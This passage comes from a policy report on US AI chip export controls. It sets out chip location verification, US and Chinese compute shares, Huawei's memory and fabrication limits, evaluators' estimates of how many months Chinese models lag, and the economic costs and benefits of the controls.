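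The argument is plausible, but it depends on BIS loosening a restriction in return, which the act would not require. The November 2026 rule exempts buyers in five countries because they are US-owned, whether or not their chips' locations can be verified. Good results from location checks could at least give the other buyers evidence to offer. If a year of checks showed that nearly all the chips exported to Thailand were still there, its government could argue that the country should be taken off the list. But if many chips were missing, BIS would have a reason to keep or extend the restrictions.

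### Who would hold the results

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that under the act, companies, not the government, would receive the location data. They would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This should reassure customers who fear surveillance. However, a chipmaker that reports a customer may lose future sales, and it would have some freedom to decide which evidence is credible.

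CSET wants an independent organization certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, to avoid this conflict of interest. Otherwise, Nvidia would decide when to report that one of its own customers had lost chips. The independent organization would have no sales to protect, and it could confirm each chip's location without sharing honest customers' data with BIS. Its records would attract spies, as a chip registry would, but that risk seems worth taking if the organization stores only serial numbers, approximate locations and the results of checks.

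## Whether the controls slow rivals, and what they cost

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and controls on memory and chipmaking equipment probably explain much of why it struggles to make more. Yet its best models are only about four to eight months behind. It is harder to establish how much further along China would be without the controls.

### How much computing power each country has

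Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and notes that their share has fallen over time. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how it starts from chipmakers' reported revenue and assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

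Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents, about 5 percent, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 would raise the share to more than 8 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million, or 14 percent, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

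ChinaTalk's figure is the most useful for judging what Chinese developers could do before November 2026, because they could train models on rented chips as well as their own. Epoch AI's ownership figure may become a better guide if the new rule on remote access works.

Customs records show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

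### What limits Chinese chip production

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output measured in computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also estimates 4 percent for 2026 and projects 2 percent for 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States. Feith and the council's analysis both favor strict controls, but Epoch AI's independent figure is close to theirs.

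Huawei's main problem in 2026 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips to use Chinese HBM. About 430,000 would use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 80,000 would use more recently smuggled HBM, and 750,000 would use slower memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 US control took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

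Huawei also depends on SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million.

Epoch AI has to estimate the output of factories that publish little about themselves, and Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Still, these figures are the best evidence that controls have had an effect, because the mechanism is clear. Huawei used foreign parts when it could get them, and a teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei now has to replace both with Chinese parts that are worse and scarcer.

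The controls on memory and equipment have therefore probably done more to limit Chinese computing power than the controls on finished chips, which Chinese companies could get around by renting.

### How far Chinese models lag behind

Evaluators usually measure the gap between US and Chinese models in months. They find the earliest US model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and compare the release dates. Epoch AI found, using its own index of capabilities, that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

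Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and UK AISI tested both models on cybersecurity tasks. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the technical paper in which DeepSeek gave its own estimate.

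| Chinese model | Skills compared | Evaluator | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | CAISI | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | DeepSeek | About 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | UK AISI | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | CAISI and UK AISI | About 4 months |

CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so it is useful to have outside corroboration from UK AISI, which reached the same result for GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills. UK AISI's results also suggest that this gap is closing, since it had measured a lag of six to ten months for openly downloadable models in 2025.

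Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent difference between the best US and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index. But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability if the tests are too easy. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI does not publish PortBench, so developers cannot train their models on its tasks.

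When the best models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, performed "significantly below" the latest leading models.

### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that rented chips have been important to one of China's leading developers. But the forecast is for a complete loss of access, and the November rule lets Chinese companies rent up to 12 million TPP without a license and apply for more. A company might also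 exaggerate its difficulties, perhaps to persuade Beijing to allow more imports.

Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The source said the new limits on computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

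Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If that is true, Z.ai has made up for some of its lack of chips with better engineering.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Supporters and opponents of the controls can both cite Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Stan reported in *White House* (2026) that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled US models to build it, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. If the official is right, Kimi K3 shows little about what a Chinese company could do under effective controls, but if Huang is right, a developer with only permitted chips came within months of the best US models.

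Later evidence has not settled the matter. In November, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far too few to build a leading model.

Uncertainty about smuggling affects the national totals too. Epoch AI, relying mainly on indictments and journalism, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled. Adding the chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home gives a total of 1.3 million to 2.6 million.

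Stockpiles delay the effect of a control, so it can look like a failure at first. Huawei's production was growing a year after the HBM control of December 2024. Policy has also changed faster than anyone could observe the results. Nvidia could sell China the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and it has been able to get licenses for the H200 since 2026. A Chinese developer may train one model on chips acquired under several different rules.

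Researchers also can't observe what China's share of computing power would have been without export controls. It might have fallen anyway, because US companies have more money to spend on computing power. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The November rule is a slightly better test, because Moonshot's forecast came early. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026. At the company's usual pace, its successor would be due in January 2027. If the interval doubled, it would be due in July 2027 or later. But US companies are also making distillation harder during this period, so a late release would not show which measure caused the delay.

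### Whether controls deny a capability or delay it

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every 3.2 months. A developer with much less computing power can therefore reach the same score later, once the cost has fallen far enough. If the developer's shortfall is the only thing holding it back, the delay is:

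Delay in years = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(13)

| Shortfall | Where a gap of about this size appears | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | US share of computing power compared with ChinaTalk's figure for China | 7.5 months |
| 25-fold | Nvidia's output in 2026 compared with Huawei's | 15 months |
| 100-fold | The same comparison in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | 22 months |

The first result is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found by comparing models directly, but some of that agreement is luck. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is for the cost of running a model rather than training one, and a developer's progress depends more on its own chips than on its country's total. The formula also assumes that Chinese developers learn of better methods as fast as US developers do.

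Some of the fall in cost comes from newer chips, which the controls are meant to keep out of China. If newer chips account for a factor of 1.5 a year, costs fall only 8.7-fold a year for a developer without them. A 25-fold shortfall would then delay that developer by about 18 months instead of 15, which does not change the conclusion.

On this evidence, the controls delay a given capability by months or perhaps two years, but cannot deny it permanently unless costs stop falling. The delay is still useful in some cases. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, four extra months give companies time to repair the flaws before a Chinese model can find them too. A delay is much less useful if the aim is to keep China's military from ever using AI to design a particular kind of weapon.

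Every later capability also arrives late as long as the shortfall lasts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Chinese companies cannot get enough chips to match that growth, the shortfall widens, and each doubling adds about three months to the delay.

The controls also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run. When a model becomes cheap enough for a Chinese company to run, a US company with five times the computing power can run five times as many copies. That matters for work that many AI agents can share, such as testing software or doing research. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the US lead may already be growing because US companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models.

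### What the controls cost

Nvidia has lost most of its business in China. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. If Nvidia had made all of Huawei's 2026 sales, they would have added roughly 6 percent to its yearly revenue of more than $200 billion. Chinese companies would probably buy considerably more than $12 billion of Nvidia's chips if they could choose freely, because Nvidia's chips are faster and have better software.

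In 2026, however, Nvidia could find buyers outside China for nearly all the chips it made. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of computing power. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026. It then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and used the capacity to make its next generation of chips for US customers. The lost Chinese sales would cost Nvidia much more if demand elsewhere fell.

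Sudden rule changes can cost more than the restrictions themselves. When the United States began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments because the chip had few buyers outside China.

Data centers in Southeast Asia stand to lose Chinese tenants. The Business Times reports that some have approached US companies as replacements, and that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7 percent drop may have several causes, but it is consistent with Chinese customers leaving. It also lets other customers rent the same chips for less.

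Compliance costs small companies proportionally more than large ones. A $250,000 audit would add little to the cost of 2,000 H100s but 2 percent to the cost of 500. Waiting for a license can cost more than the audit. An operator in São Paulo that waits three months to install 500 B300s loses up to $7.8 million in rental income at the November price, although it also saves the cost of running them.

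The controls give Chinese companies a reason to improve domestic chips and software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Without Nvidia chips, it would have had to keep working with Huawei until the software improved. Epoch AI thinks such cooperation could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, though it remains years behind.

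Allied governments and companies that want to depend less on the United States have few other sources of chips, since Huawei struggles to supply even its Chinese customers. They can replace US models more easily, because anyone can download GLM-5.2, but they would probably still run it on Nvidia hardware. In the longer term, toolmakers in Europe and Japan have a reason to remove US parts from their machines. The MATCH Act would strengthen that reason, but its broad definition of US content would also make it harder to act on.

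### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters of tighter controls, including Feith and the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that computing power is the clearest US advantage and that selling chips to China gives it away. Nvidia and others who want sales to continue argue that a ban leaves a large market to Huawei, which will use the revenue to catch up.

They disagree mainly about whether Huawei is short of parts or short of customers. Nvidia's sales to China take business from Huawei only if Huawei is short of customers.

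For 2026, the evidence favors those who want tighter controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories could barely keep up with Huawei's orders, and Epoch AI's figures show that Huawei could make few chips from Chinese memory. IFP adds that Beijing can create customers for Huawei by keeping US chips out of certain uses, so US sales would have little effect on Huawei's market even if Huawei could make more chips. The case for sales is stronger on software, which improves as more developers use it, whether or not Huawei has enough memory.

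A more skeptical view is that controls can help the United States stay ahead but cannot be the main reason it does. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concludes that they "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them." The falling cost of AI supports this view. So does the fact that China has stayed within months of the leader with perhaps a seventh of the world's computing power.

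The answer to the main dispute may change as China builds more memory factories. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese suppliers to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Huawei could then make many more chips, but they would compare worse with Nvidia's. Chinese buyers free to choose would have more reason to prefer Nvidia, and losing those buyers would hurt Huawei more than it does now.
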